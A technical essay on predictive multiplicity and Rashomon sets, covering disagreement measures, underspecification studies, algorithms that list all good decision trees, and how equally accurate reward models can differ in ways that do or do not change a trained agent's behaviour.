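*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) introduced two measures of how much the predictions of good models conflict. Both compare a baseline model h₀, usually the most accurate one, with every other model h in the Rashomon set.

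Ambiguity is the share of examples on which at least one model in the set disagrees with the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share on which any single model disagrees with it. For n examples,

ambiguity = (1/n) × sum over examples of [max over h of D(h, x)],

discrepancy = max over h of [(1/n) × sum over examples of D(h, x)],

where D(h, x) is 1 if h and h₀ give different predictions for example x, and 0 if they agree. Ambiguity counts every case that depends on the choice of model. Discrepancy gives the most that could change if a developer swapped the baseline for one rival.

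Marx and colleagues illustrate the difference with 100 points in four equal groups. Each point has two features, and its label is positive if exactly one of them is 1. No linear classifier gets more than 75 points right, and four classifiers reach that score:

| Features | True label | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | − | − | − | − | + |
| 0, 1 | + | + | + | − | + |
| 1, 0 | + | + | − | + | + |
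| 1, 1 | − | + | − | − | − |

Any two of these classifiers disagree on 50 points, so the discrepancy is 50 per cent. But in every group, one classifier disagrees with the other three, so the ambiguity is 100 per cent.

Ambiguity and discrepancy are lower for the ten comparisons between factual answers, at 20 per cent each. With length alone as the baseline, sourcing alone ranks two of the ten pairs differently, and no equally accurate weighted sum reverses any of the other eight.

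The baseline's error rate limits the discrepancy:

discrepancy ≤ 2 × error(h₀) + ε.

Two models can give different answers to a yes-or-no question only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreements can't outnumber their combined errors. A model that uses only length has an error of 10 per cent, so its discrepancy with an equally accurate model can be at most 20 per cent, and a model that uses only sourcing reaches that limit. If the second model can be up to one percentage point less accurate than the first, the limit is 51 per cent for a reward model with 75 per cent accuracy and 11 per cent for one with 95 per cent accuracy.

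More accurate models do not always disagree less. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, point out that accurate models often have more complicated boundaries between categories. A small change in training can then shift the boundary in more places.

Marx and colleagues measured how much similarly accurate classifiers disagree about people in the US criminal justice system. Their best-known dataset comes from an investigation of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The best linear classifier on that dataset was wrong about a third of the time. Among linear classifiers with an error rate within one percentage point of that, ambiguity was 44 per cent and discrepancy was 17 per cent. Across eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 per cent.

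These figures depend on a deliberate search for conflict. For each person in the data, an optimisation program looked for the most accurate linear classifier that reversed the baseline's prediction for that person. The person counted towards ambiguity if this classifier's error was within the tolerance. When the researchers instead fitted 1,100 ordinary logistic regressions with different settings, they found only 10 per cent ambiguity and 7 per cent discrepancy. A developer who retrains a model several times and sees little change therefore hasn't shown that all the good models agree.

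Reward models produce numbers, so a developer may also want to know how much a score changes from one model to another. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends both measures to probabilities by counting an example when its estimate changes by at least a chosen amount, δ. For a reward model, the Bradley-Terry probability for a pair of answers is a better quantity to use than the raw score. A model that rewards only length and one that rewards only sourcing give nearly opposite probabilities for the 1,000-word answer with no sources.

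### The same predictions for different reasons

Models can work differently even when ambiguity and discrepancy are both zero. Black and colleagues call this procedural multiplicity. They describe two credit-scoring models that make identical predictions, but the explanation for one refers to gender and the explanation for the other to income and tax payments.

In a similar case, Marx and colleagues used the COMPAS data to compare their baseline model with a rival that had the same error rate and disagreed with it on 0.0 per cent of the test set. The baseline gave a weight of 0.5 to being 25 or younger and 16.4 to having at least two prior offences. The rival gave them 10.3 and 19.8. Someone who read only the baseline would conclude that youth hardly matters, although the rival gives it about half the weight of two prior offences.

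Apicella and colleagues looked for the same effect in neural networks. They compared pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input, using four attribution methods, which estimate how much each input feature influenced a prediction. On tabular data, networks with different starting weights generally shared fewer of their most important features than networks that differed only in the order of their training data. The gap was smaller for images. Attribution methods can disagree even about a single network, so these results are weaker evidence than the COMPAS weights, which anyone can read exactly.

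### What a random seed can decide

These models looked different but often made the same predictions on familiar data. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) links Breiman's effect to underspecification, where such differences start to matter on unfamiliar inputs. The main evidence comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020).

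A model might fail after training because the data favour a bad rule, in which case other models trained in the same way should share the fault. It might also fail because the data leave the choice of rule open, and then models trained in the same way may behave differently from one another. Retraining with a new seed can therefore help a developer tell which problem they have.

Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic:

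change in infections = β × I × (S/N) − I/D.

Here, I is the number of people infected, S is the number susceptible, N is the population, β is the transmission rate, and D is how many days a person stays infectious. At first, nearly everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Early data determine this difference but not β or D separately.

For example, a growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. The first epidemic peaks with about 30 per cent of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5 per cent. D'Amour and colleagues showed that the fitting procedure's starting value of D could determine its forecast. The capped and uncapped length rewards pose the same problem beyond 500 words.

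D'Amour and colleagues then tested whether this happens in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images gave little indication of which copies would be most accurate on the pixelated ones.

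Two copies disagreed on 51 per cent of the photographs in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, compared with 25 per cent of ordinary images of the same kinds of object. But accuracy on ObjectNet was only about 26 per cent, so many of the disagreements were probably between two wrong answers.

D'Amour and colleagues' experiment with BERT, an early language model, is closer to reward modelling because they fine-tuned the model to give a score. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. To test the 100 resulting models for gender stereotypes, they had each one rate how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". They did this for many professions and measured how closely the gap between the two ratings followed the real share of women in each profession.

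All 100 models did about equally well on the main task, where their scores correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between their gender gaps and the employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Better performance on the main task was only weakly correlated with stronger stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a gender correlation measured on one trained model describes that model, not the method that produced it.

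This is strong evidence that a seed can affect what a model relies on. But every model's gender gaps followed the employment figures to some degree, so someone who examined only one model would have been right about the direction of the association in the other 99. They could still have been badly wrong about its strength.

Developers don't have to let a random seed determine which model they use, and Black and colleagues see multiplicity partly as an opportunity to choose a fairer model without losing accuracy. But a second criterion may not narrow the choice to one model. When Marx and colleagues chose among their COMPAS models by how equally accurate they were across racial groups, 102 models came within one per cent of the best on that measure too.

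### Large sets that mostly agree

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found much less conflict. Singh and Castillo examined RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Using records of about 17,500 releases, they built 78 scoring rules with similar error rates. Each rule adds a whole number of points for each risk factor.

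The points for a given factor varied widely between the rules, but the predictions varied much less. Two rules chosen at random agreed on 91 per cent of the people released in 2019, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 per cent. The rules disagreed mostly on people whose scores were close to the threshold.

Singh and Castillo also worked out how bad the disagreement could have been. For a large pool of models with an average error of e, the average agreement between two models is at least about

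1 − 2e(1 − e).

With an error of 30 per cent, agreement between models can fall as low as 58 per cent, which happens when they spread their errors evenly over everyone. The real rules agreed far more because they mostly made mistakes about the same people.

The contrast with COMPAS is smaller than it appears. If the 78 rules agree on nearly 70 per cent of people, their ambiguity is a little over 30 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for COMPAS. Singh and Castillo also did not search for the worst case for each person, so their pool could be missing some conflicts.

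Their rules also had to ensure that no adverse factor lowered a person's risk score and that error rates were similar across groups. Singh and Castillo suggest that these conditions may have helped produce the agreement. A developer could restrict a reward model in a similar way. In the ten-comparison example, requiring that sources never lower the reward would exclude the rule that takes off a point for each source, but it would still allow the rule based on length alone and the rule based on sourcing alone.

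Results for neural networks also vary with the task. In the pools that Apicella and colleagues trained, ambiguity reached about 50 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, but was typically below 20 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. These figures can make disagreement seem more common than it is, because an image counts as ambiguous even if only one network out of as many as 100 disagrees with the rest.

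### When the differences matter

The RisCanvi results support the reply to this argument that a large set of good models matters only if its members differ on inputs that will occur. Black and colleagues note that any two models with different boundaries between categories will disagree about some possible input, but that nobody will observe the difference if the data contain no such input. If two COMPAS classifiers would make the same prediction about every future defendant, a court's choice between them does not affect any defendant.

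This reply works for outcomes but not for reasons, because a reader would still get a different idea of how much youth matters from each of the two COMPAS classifiers.

Another reply is that some of the competing models are wrong in ways that a developer can correct. Suppose one model gives a group of cases an 80 per cent chance of a positive outcome and another gives the same group a 40 per cent chance. The true rate can match at most one of them. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) uses this fact to reduce disagreement between models. Its method finds the two models that disagree most, uses held-out data to see which does worse on the disputed cases, and moves that model's predictions towards the observed outcomes and the average of all the models. Repeating this often reduced disagreement almost to zero, with competitive accuracy.

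This shows that a large Rashomon set can partly reflect errors that more careful fitting would remove. But the method needs outcomes for the disputed cases. The ten comparisons include only two such cases, one favoring length and the other sourcing, and no 1,000-word answers.

### From classifiers to reward models

The two measures and the limit on discrepancy apply directly to held-out comparisons, because choosing the better of two answers is a yes-or-no prediction. The percentages don't transfer to reward models, because they depend on the task, the type of model and the amount of noise. Preference data are often noisy, so reward models could disagree on many comparisons, but classifier experiments can't show how often they do.

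Reward models also differ from classifiers in how developers use them. A small change in a classifier's score changes its prediction only if the score crosses a threshold, whereas reinforcement learning uses the size of the reward. Ambiguity and discrepancy count only reversed predictions, so they can miss differences that affect a policy.

The reply about inputs that will occur is also weaker for reward models, because a reward model influences which answers the policy learns to produce, whereas a court's risk tool does not determine which defendants it scores. Training may therefore produce the inputs that expose a difference between two reward models, such as 1,000-word answers under the length reward.

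### Which conclusions the argument damages

The argument doesn't affect conclusions about what this model rewards, and it only slightly weakens predictions about an agent trained on it. If anything, underspecification is a reason to examine the model in use. D'Amour and colleagues found that models with nearly identical test accuracy could behave differently on unfamiliar images, so they recommend testing directly for the behaviour a developer needs. For a readable reward model, that testing can include checking the rules.

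Inspecting one model is a much less reliable way to predict what a retrained model would show. For example, the strength of BERT's gender associations changed when only the random seed changed. One reward model alone gives a developer no evidence about which of its rules would reappear after retraining.

The argument also weakens any conclusion about what people value. The judges in the ten comparisons may still have preferred longer answers. The evidence for this would be stronger if every good model rewarded length, although *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* warns that models can agree and all be wrong. A developer has to look at more than one model to find out whether they agree.

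## The case for working with the whole set of good models

Rudin and colleagues recommend finding the Rashomon set, meaning every good model in a chosen class, and they see a large set as mostly beneficial. A large set probably includes a simple model, and people can choose the model that best fits what they know or need. A conclusion that holds for every model in the set also doesn't depend on which one a training run happened to return.

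Rudin and colleagues make this case mainly for tabular data, in which each example is a row of named features, and for outcomes that are partly random. A reward tree over distances and altitudes uses tabular data, but a language model that scores essays uses text. They accept that neural networks suit text and images.

### Why a simple model probably exists

Their main example is a set of credit records that FICO, an American credit-scoring company, released for a competition to predict who would default on a loan. The organisers thought no interpretable model could do this accurately. Rudin and colleagues tried seven kinds of model, from logistic regression to an eight-layer neural network. Average accuracy ranged only from 69.7 to 73.8 per cent, and the most accurate of the seven was interpretable. A decision tree with seven leaves, which took 8.1 seconds to find, reached about 72 per cent.

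Semenova, Rudin and Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), offer an explanation for results like this. They start from the Rashomon ratio, the fraction of a class of models that belongs to the Rashomon set:

Rashomon ratio = models in the Rashomon set ÷ models in the class.

For a class with infinitely many models, volumes replace the counts.

The simplest version of the argument treats the simple models as a random sample from a larger class of complex ones. If a fraction p of the complex class is good, the chance that none of N simple models is good is about (1 − p)ᴺ. With 100,000 simple models, that chance falls to 0.5 per cent when p is only 0.0053 per cent.

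Real simple models aren't a random sample, so Semenova and colleagues also prove a version without that assumption. It requires that every good complex model have a simple model nearby, meaning one with nearly the same outputs, and that nearby models have similar errors. If the Rashomon set is packed with balls that don't overlap, each wide enough to contain a simple model, the set must contain at least as many simple models as balls. A larger set has room for more balls.

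To test the idea, researchers ran five standard methods on 38 datasets. They estimated each dataset's Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 decision trees on every split of the data. When the ratio was large, all five methods, simple and complex, reached accuracies within about five points of one another. The methods also performed similarly on some datasets with small ratios.

However, a "large" ratio in these tests was only about 10⁻³⁷ per cent. A random sample of 100,000 models would almost certainly contain no good ones, so the argument depends on the assumption that simple models lie close to complex ones. Rudin and colleagues find this reasonable for trees, because shallow trees can approximate deeper ones. As a rough check, a developer can train several kinds of reward model on the same comparisons. If they are about equally accurate, a search for a simple one is more likely to succeed.

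### What noisy judgements do to the set

Rudin and colleagues describe how noisy outcomes lead developers to choose simpler models. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so complex models fit chance patterns in the training data and do worse on new data. Developers notice this and switch to a simpler class of models. The Rashomon ratio, the fraction of models in a class that perform nearly as well as the best one, is higher in the simpler class.

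Noise can also enlarge the set directly. Semenova and colleagues consider labels that flip at random with some probability ρ below one half. A model's expected error then becomes

error on noisy labels = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × error on clean labels.

Every difference in error between two models is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. For example, flipping 10 per cent of the labels turns errors of 20 and 21.2 per cent into 26 and 26.96 per cent. With a tolerance of one percentage point, this brings the second model into the Rashomon set. Semenova and colleagues prove that this kind of noise can't shrink the set when the error is an average over the full data distribution. But the set may stay the same if no models were just outside the old limit.

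Clean data can also produce a large Rashomon set. Semenova and colleagues studied a single measurement that follows one bell curve for positive cases and another for negative ones, with a threshold to separate them. In their numerical checks, the Rashomon set was smallest when the centres of the curves were about two standard deviations apart. The set is larger when the curves are further apart, because almost any threshold between them works well, and when they are closer together, because no threshold works well and many are about equally poor.

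Preference data are noisy enough for these effects to matter. Annotators on Anthropic-HH agree 63 per cent of the time. If every pair has a right answer and annotators miss it independently and equally often, each annotator's error rate ρ is about 24.5 per cent. Noise at this rate multiplies differences in accuracy by 1 − 2ρ, or about 0.51, so a reward model that is two points worse at predicting the right answers would look only about one point worse on the labels.

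But much of the disagreement may not be random. Wang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several people judged the same items. In MultiPref, annotators took opposite sides on 45.6 per cent of the pairs when giving an overall preference, but agreed fully on 87 per cent of the items when judging harmlessness. In HelpSteer2, people rated the helpfulness of single answers from 0 to 4. Their ratings differed by at least two points for 43.5 per cent of the answers and fell into separate clusters for 28 per cent.

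Separate clusters suggest that some annotators want different things. If one group likes long answers and another likes sources, collecting more labels won't identify a single correct reward. The Rashomon set may then include some rewards closer to the first group's preferences and others closer to the second's, so choosing one would partly mean choosing between the groups.

Labels without noise can have the opposite effect. Rudin and colleagues point out that the Rashomon set can be extremely small when a complicated rule determines every label exactly. A developer who trains a small tree to imitate an existing neural reward model is in this situation and should expect to lose accuracy, whereas one who fits a tree to people's noisy judgements may lose very little.

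### How TreeFARMS lists every good tree

We can prove that simple models exist without finding one. Listing all the good trees is hard because even with only ten yes-or-no features and at most four levels of tests, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first algorithm to list the full Rashomon set of small decision trees for real datasets.

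TreeFARMS gives each tree a score, where lower is better:

objective = share of examples misclassified + λ × number of leaves.

A tree's score is its error plus a penalty of λ for each leaf. If λ is 0.01, a tree with five leaves and an error of 20 per cent scores 0.25, and an extra leaf has to correct at least 1 per cent of the examples to keep the score from rising.

TreeFARMS first uses an existing algorithm to find the tree with the lowest score, then sets a threshold at (1 + ε) times that score. If the best tree scores 0.25 and ε is 0.05, the Rashomon set contains every tree that scores 0.2625 or less.

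Next, the algorithm builds trees from the top down and discards a partial tree once no extension of it could meet the threshold. It checks this by adding the errors in the finished leaves to the penalty for all the leaves so far, counting no errors for the unfinished leaves. If a partial tree has four leaves and the finished ones already misclassify 23 per cent of the examples, its score can't fall below 0.27, so the algorithm discards it and every tree that extends it.

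Some errors in the unfinished leaves are unavoidable, which allows a stricter check. If ten examples have identical features but three have a different label from the rest, every tree will get at least three of the ten wrong. TreeFARMS adds these errors to the lowest possible score. It also stops extending a tree if the penalty for one more leaf would take that score over the threshold.

The last step is to store the surviving trees compactly. Many subtrees have exactly the same score because errors are counted in whole numbers, so TreeFARMS groups subtrees that cover the same examples and have the same score. It builds larger trees by referring to these groups instead of copying their contents.

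Xin and colleagues illustrate this with ten examples that a first test splits in half. The left half has five possible subtrees in three groups with scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The right half has three subtrees in two groups with scores of 0.20 and 0.10. These subtrees combine into 15 possible trees, but the algorithm only has to add six pairs of scores. With a threshold of 0.40, it rejects the pair that adds up to 0.50 and keeps the other 14 trees.

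On Monk2, a small standard dataset, TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ trees in 46 seconds. A method that samples trees at random found 488 different ones in the same time. Methods that retrained on many subsets of the data found around 20,000. Most of the trees from these alternatives were not good enough to belong to the Rashomon set. This is strong evidence that retraining finds only a tiny part of the set.

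TreeFARMS took about three seconds on the COMPAS data. With a lower penalty per leaf and a tolerance of 15 per cent, the set of good models grew to about 10¹² trees, too many to hold in memory. TreeFARMS can still draw random trees from a set that large, because it keeps a count of the trees in each group.

### Faster and incomplete lists

A developer who sets the tolerance too high may have to wait for billions of trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents SORTD, an algorithm that avoids this by producing the best tree first, then the second best, and so on. A developer who stops it early already has the best trees.

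SORTD keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side of a split. The best tree combines the first item on each list. For the next tree, the algorithm tries moving one place down either list and takes the lower total. In one example, the best pair scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. The next candidates are 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42 and 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, so SORTD returns the tree scoring 0.42 and saves the one scoring 0.50 for later. SORTD ran up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS.

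Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, make the search much faster by accepting a slightly incomplete list of good trees. TreeFARMS keeps many branches that won't lead to good trees for a long time, because it scores unfinished leaves as if they will make almost no errors. For each possible split, their algorithm, PRAXIS, quickly builds a good tree on each side and adds the two scores. If the total is over the threshold, it discards the split. When it later finds a better tree for one side, it raises the limit for the other side and searches that side again.

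The quick trees may be worse than the best possible ones, so PRAXIS can wrongly discard a split that leads to a good tree. This seldom happened in tests. On 22 datasets for which the researchers had the exact set, PRAXIS recovered an average of at least 98.4 per cent of the trees on each dataset, and often all of them. The savings in time were very large:

| Dataset | Examples | Features | PRAXIS | SORTD | TreeFARMS |
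|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 seconds | 7 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 0.8 seconds | 11 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 seconds | 34 hours | did not finish |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 minutes | did not finish | did not finish |

Here, "did not finish" means the algorithm needed more than 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory. On Churn, PRAXIS used about 0.3 gigabytes and SORTD used about 22. Nobody knows what share of the Higgs trees PRAXIS found, because no exact list exists for comparison.

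The trees that PRAXIS misses matter for some questions, such as whether any equally accurate tree ignores a certain feature. If the complete list contains no such tree, none exists within the chosen limits, but if PRAXIS's list contains none, there could still be one among the trees it missed.

### Choosing a model from the set

Once a developer has the set of good trees, they can add a requirement by checking each tree against it, without retraining. Rudin and colleagues consider this a major benefit, because in their experience people are rarely satisfied with the first interpretable model they see. People notice a model's flaws only when they read it, and often can't state all their requirements beforehand. TimberTrek, an interactive viewer, lets users explore 1,365 of the best trees for the COMPAS data.

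In a 2026 keynote, Rudin argued that algorithms should return all sufficiently good models by default, and gave an example from New York's power grid. An early model recommended which manholes to repair, but engineers couldn't understand its recommendations. After interpretable models replaced it, the engineers could find mistakes, and accuracy improved.

A developer choosing among equally accurate reward trees could also reject any with an absurd rule, such as rewarding a car for facing away from its goal. If the developer is right about which rules are absurd, the chosen tree should behave better on unfamiliar inputs than one picked at random.

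However, choosing a tree in this way makes its rules weaker evidence about the judges. A developer with 10⁸ good trees can probably find one that matches what they already believed people value, so its rules would partly reflect the developer's beliefs. To learn what the preference data support, the developer needs to look for features that matter in every good tree.

### What the good models have in common

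Xin and colleagues measure how much each tree depends on a feature by swapping that feature's values between examples and checking how much the tree's score rises:

reliance = (error after swapping + λ × leaves) ÷ (original error + λ × leaves).

A reliance of 1 means the swap had no effect. Calculating reliance for every tree in the Rashomon set gives a lowest and a highest value for each feature, a range known as model class reliance. If the lowest value is high, every good tree depends on the feature, and if the highest is close to 1, none depends on it much.

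In a survey about whether people would accept a coupon for a bar, the features that recorded how often they already went to bars had the highest minimum and maximum importance across the good trees, so every good tree depended on them heavily. In the COMPAS data, features that counted prior offences had high maximum importance, which shows only that some good trees depend on them heavily.

Ranges for single features can hide what the models share. In the ten comparisons between factual answers, a weighted sum is among the most accurate whenever its weights on length and sourcing add up to more than zero. A reward for only one of these features can meet that condition, so the lowest reliance on each is 1, meaning no reliance. Yet every good weighted sum uses at least one of them, and every one gives a higher score to an answer that is both 100 words longer and has one more source. A developer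 can establish this without choosing between the rewards, but one who looked only at the ranges might conclude that neither feature is needed.

Even this agreement depends on the class of models. The length reward capped at 500 words fits the ten comparisons equally well but is not a weighted sum. It would give the same score to a 900-word answer and a 1,000-word answer with one more source. The full set of good models in one class therefore can't show what every possible reward model would do.

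The set also depends on the particular judgements in the data. In the ten comparisons, one hurried judgement would be enough to make length look essential.

The Rashomon importance distribution addresses this problem. It creates many new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and finds the Rashomon set for each. It then combines the importance of each feature across all the models in these sets. Rudin and colleagues report that this gives much more stable results than other approaches and more accurately identifies the features that really matter.

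The ten comparisons show why resampling helps. With a tolerance of zero, about 35 per cent of the resampled datasets would make length look essential, because they include the pair that favours length more often than the pair that favours sourcing. Another 35 per cent would make sourcing look essential, and the remaining 29 per cent would make neither look essential. A developer who saw these results would know that they can't determine from the data which feature matters.

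A wider tolerance also gives some protection against small changes in the data. Xin and colleagues prove that if someone removes a share k of the examples, the best tree for the remaining data is still in the original set as long as

ε ≥ 2k ÷ (best objective on the full data).

If the best objective is 0.25, a tolerance of 8 per cent is enough to cover the removal of any 1 per cent of the examples. Covering the removal of 3 per cent requires a tolerance of 24 per cent, and the set of good models may then be very large.

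### Approximating two million trees with 500

For some purposes, a small sample of good models can replace the full set. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) wanted a low-compute way to identify people about whom good models disagree. They trained decision trees with different random seeds, depths and splitting rules, each on a resampled version of the data, and kept the accurate ones.

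On the COMPAS data, 500 of these trees had an ambiguity of 48 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the full TreeFARMS set of more than two million trees. The small sample was therefore enough to identify most of the disputed cases.

In an experiment with artificial data, 200 trees trained on resampled data identified the disputed cases better than 10,000 trees trained on the same data with different settings. This may help explain why Marx and colleagues, who changed the settings but not the data, found only 10 per cent ambiguity among 1,100 logistic regressions on COMPAS.

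The result does not contradict Xin and colleagues' finding that retraining discovers only a tiny part of the Rashomon set, because a few hundred trees can include most of the possible disagreements about people while missing almost all the possible trees. Frohnapfel and colleagues did not test whether a small sample also captures the range of rules or the importance of features, which a developer would need in order to know what the good models share.

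### Why reward trees are harder to list

Reward trees seem well suited to these methods, but no one appears to have published an algorithm that lists all the good ones. The main obstacle is that preferences compare trajectories by their total scores. In Bewley and Lecue's description, a trajectory's score is the sum, over all leaves, of each leaf's reward times the number of time steps the trajectory spends there.

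Suppose trajectory A spends six steps in leaf 1 and four in leaf 2, while trajectory B spends three steps in leaf 1 and seven in leaf 3. Writing r₁, r₂ and r₃ for the rewards of the leaves, the tree prefers A when

6r₁ + 4r₂ > 3r₁ + 7r₃, or 3r₁ + 4r₂ > 7r₃.

Nobody can tell whether leaf 1 has the right reward without knowing the rewards of the other two leaves. But in an ordinary classification tree, each example falls into one leaf, and that leaf's errors stay the same however the rest of the tree grows.

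At almost every step, TreeFARMS depends on the errors in one part of a tree being independent of the rest. It counts the errors in finished leaves before building the rest of the tree, and it combines left and right subtrees by adding their scores, as SORTD and PRAXIS also do. In a reward tree, changing the left subtree can change which comparisons the right subtree gets wrong, so their scores can't simply be added.

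The difficulty remains even if each written answer falls into a single leaf, because the two answers in a comparison can fall into different leaves. It is worse for the soft trees Kalra and Brown trained, in which every leaf affects every score.

A developer could avoid the obstacle by changing the objective. The algorithm of Bewley and colleagues already gives every time step a target number by spreading returns evenly, and a tree that predicts these numbers is an ordinary regression tree. Each leaf's squared error then doesn't depend on the other leaves, and Arslan and colleagues showed that SORTD can list regression trees. The developer could list the trees that predict the targets well, test each one on the original comparisons and keep the accurate ones.

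But the result would still rely on spreading rewards evenly, the assumption that led to the RoboCar tree's mistaken corridor rule. It could also miss trees that predict preferences well but don't match the targets. Xin and colleagues proved that a wide enough set of accurate classification trees must contain every tree that does well on certain other measures. A developer would need a similar proof for regression trees to be sure a list of them included every good reward tree.

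The obstacle disappears when the reward is a weighted sum of named features. The difference between two scores is then the same weighted sum of the differences in features. This makes predicting a preference ordinary linear classification, so a developer could apply Marx and colleagues' search for conflicting linear classifiers directly to the comparisons.

A developer can grow many reward trees from resampled comparisons and keep the accurate ones, as Frohnapfel and colleagues did with classifiers. But the standard algorithm for reward trees adds one split at a time and never revises earlier splits. Rudin and colleagues note that CART, an older method that grows classification trees in the same way, rarely finds a member of the Rashomon set even after many runs on different subsamples. If the same is true of reward trees, repeated runs could miss all the best ones. The search algorithm might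 then be partly responsible for the performance that Bewley and colleagues' trees lost in the flight simulator, and better trees of the same size might exist.

An algorithm that listed reward trees would have to handle leaf rewards that can take any value, whereas each leaf of a classification tree has only a few possible labels. For each set of tests, a developer would have to describe a whole region of good reward values, which is closer to what posterior and feasible-set methods do. Many rewards in that region would be equivalent, such as those that differ only in scale.

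## Which differences between reward functions change behaviour

Several accurate reward models may differ in every score they assign. Some of these differences have no effect on what the agent does, so the models conflict less than they seem to. Others can change the agent's behaviour even though no comparison in the data reveals them. This complicates even the safest of the four conclusions, about what a single model rewards, because a reader can copy every score correctly and still misdescribe the behaviour they encourage.

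### A constant for each prompt

The simplest harmless difference is an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt x. Suppose r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x) for every answer y. The gap between two answers to the same prompt is then

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Adding a term c(x) that depends only on the prompt x changes the rewards of all answers to that prompt equally, so the difference in reward between any two of them stays the same. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only this difference, so the preference probabilities don't change either. Preference data therefore can't determine c(x) if each comparison is between answers to the same prompt.

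The constant doesn't change the best policy either. RLHF usually rewards high scores while penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, gives the best policy under this arrangement:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) ÷ Z(x).

Here π₀ is the starting policy, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Adding c(x) multiplies both the numerator for every answer and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels.

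Doubling every score keeps the order in which the reward ranks policies, but in this formula it has the same effect as halving β. Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to give either of two answers, one answer scores two points higher, and β is 2. The trained policy gives the better answer 73 per cent of the time. With doubled scores and the same β, it does so 88 per cent of the time. Differences in scale can also make one model look far more biased than another. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) measured an average occupational bias of 26.975 points in one reward model and 0.002 in another, and attributes the gap to the models' arbitrary scales.

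The prompt constant matters when a developer compares answers to different prompts, for example to pick the best examples for a training set. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took 378 prompts with four answers each and kept the 30 per cent of answers that a reward model scored highest. They then subtracted the model's average score for each prompt, estimated from separate answers, and repeated the selection. The subtraction left the ranking of answers within each prompt unchanged, but across six open reward models it replaced between 23 and 50 per cent of the selected answers. The average human rating of the selection fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

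The constants in these models therefore held useful information about which prompts had good answers, which ordinary accuracy can't measure. In a separate experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched reward models with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. Among the larger models, those without the target were slightly more accurate within prompts (76.1 per cent against 75.3), but they selected answers that people had rated 0.12 points lower.

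Whether a bias affects behaviour can depend on whether it changes the relative scores of answers to the same prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that a widely used reward model gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. GRPO, a training method, compares several answers to the same prompt, so the part of this preference that raises all their scores equally has no effect. However, the reward model also gave higher scores to content tailored to the person in the prompt, and GRPO passes that preference on to the policy.

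### Potential shaping

In tasks with several steps, a reward can move between steps without changing which policy is best. Researchers call this potential shaping. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. The agent gains the potential of each state it enters and gives it back on leaving.

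For example, suppose an agent walks from A to B to End, with no discounting, so γ = 1. The original reward is 0 for the first step and 1 for the second. Now give B a potential of 5 and leave A and End at 0:

| Step | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | + 5 − 0 | 5 |
| B to End | 1 | + 0 − 5 | −4 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose there is also a shortcut from A straight to End worth 0.5. Shaping leaves the shortcut at 0.5 and the route through B at 1, so the agent should still go through B. It can't gain by walking back and forth either, because returning from B to A loses the 5 points it got for entering B. A plain bonus of 5 for entering B, with no matching deduction for leaving, would make circling between A and B the best policy. A person reading the original would probably say that it rewards reaching End, but might say that the shaped version rewards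 reaching B and punishes finishing. They might even report the −4 as a fault, although shaping didn't change the best route.

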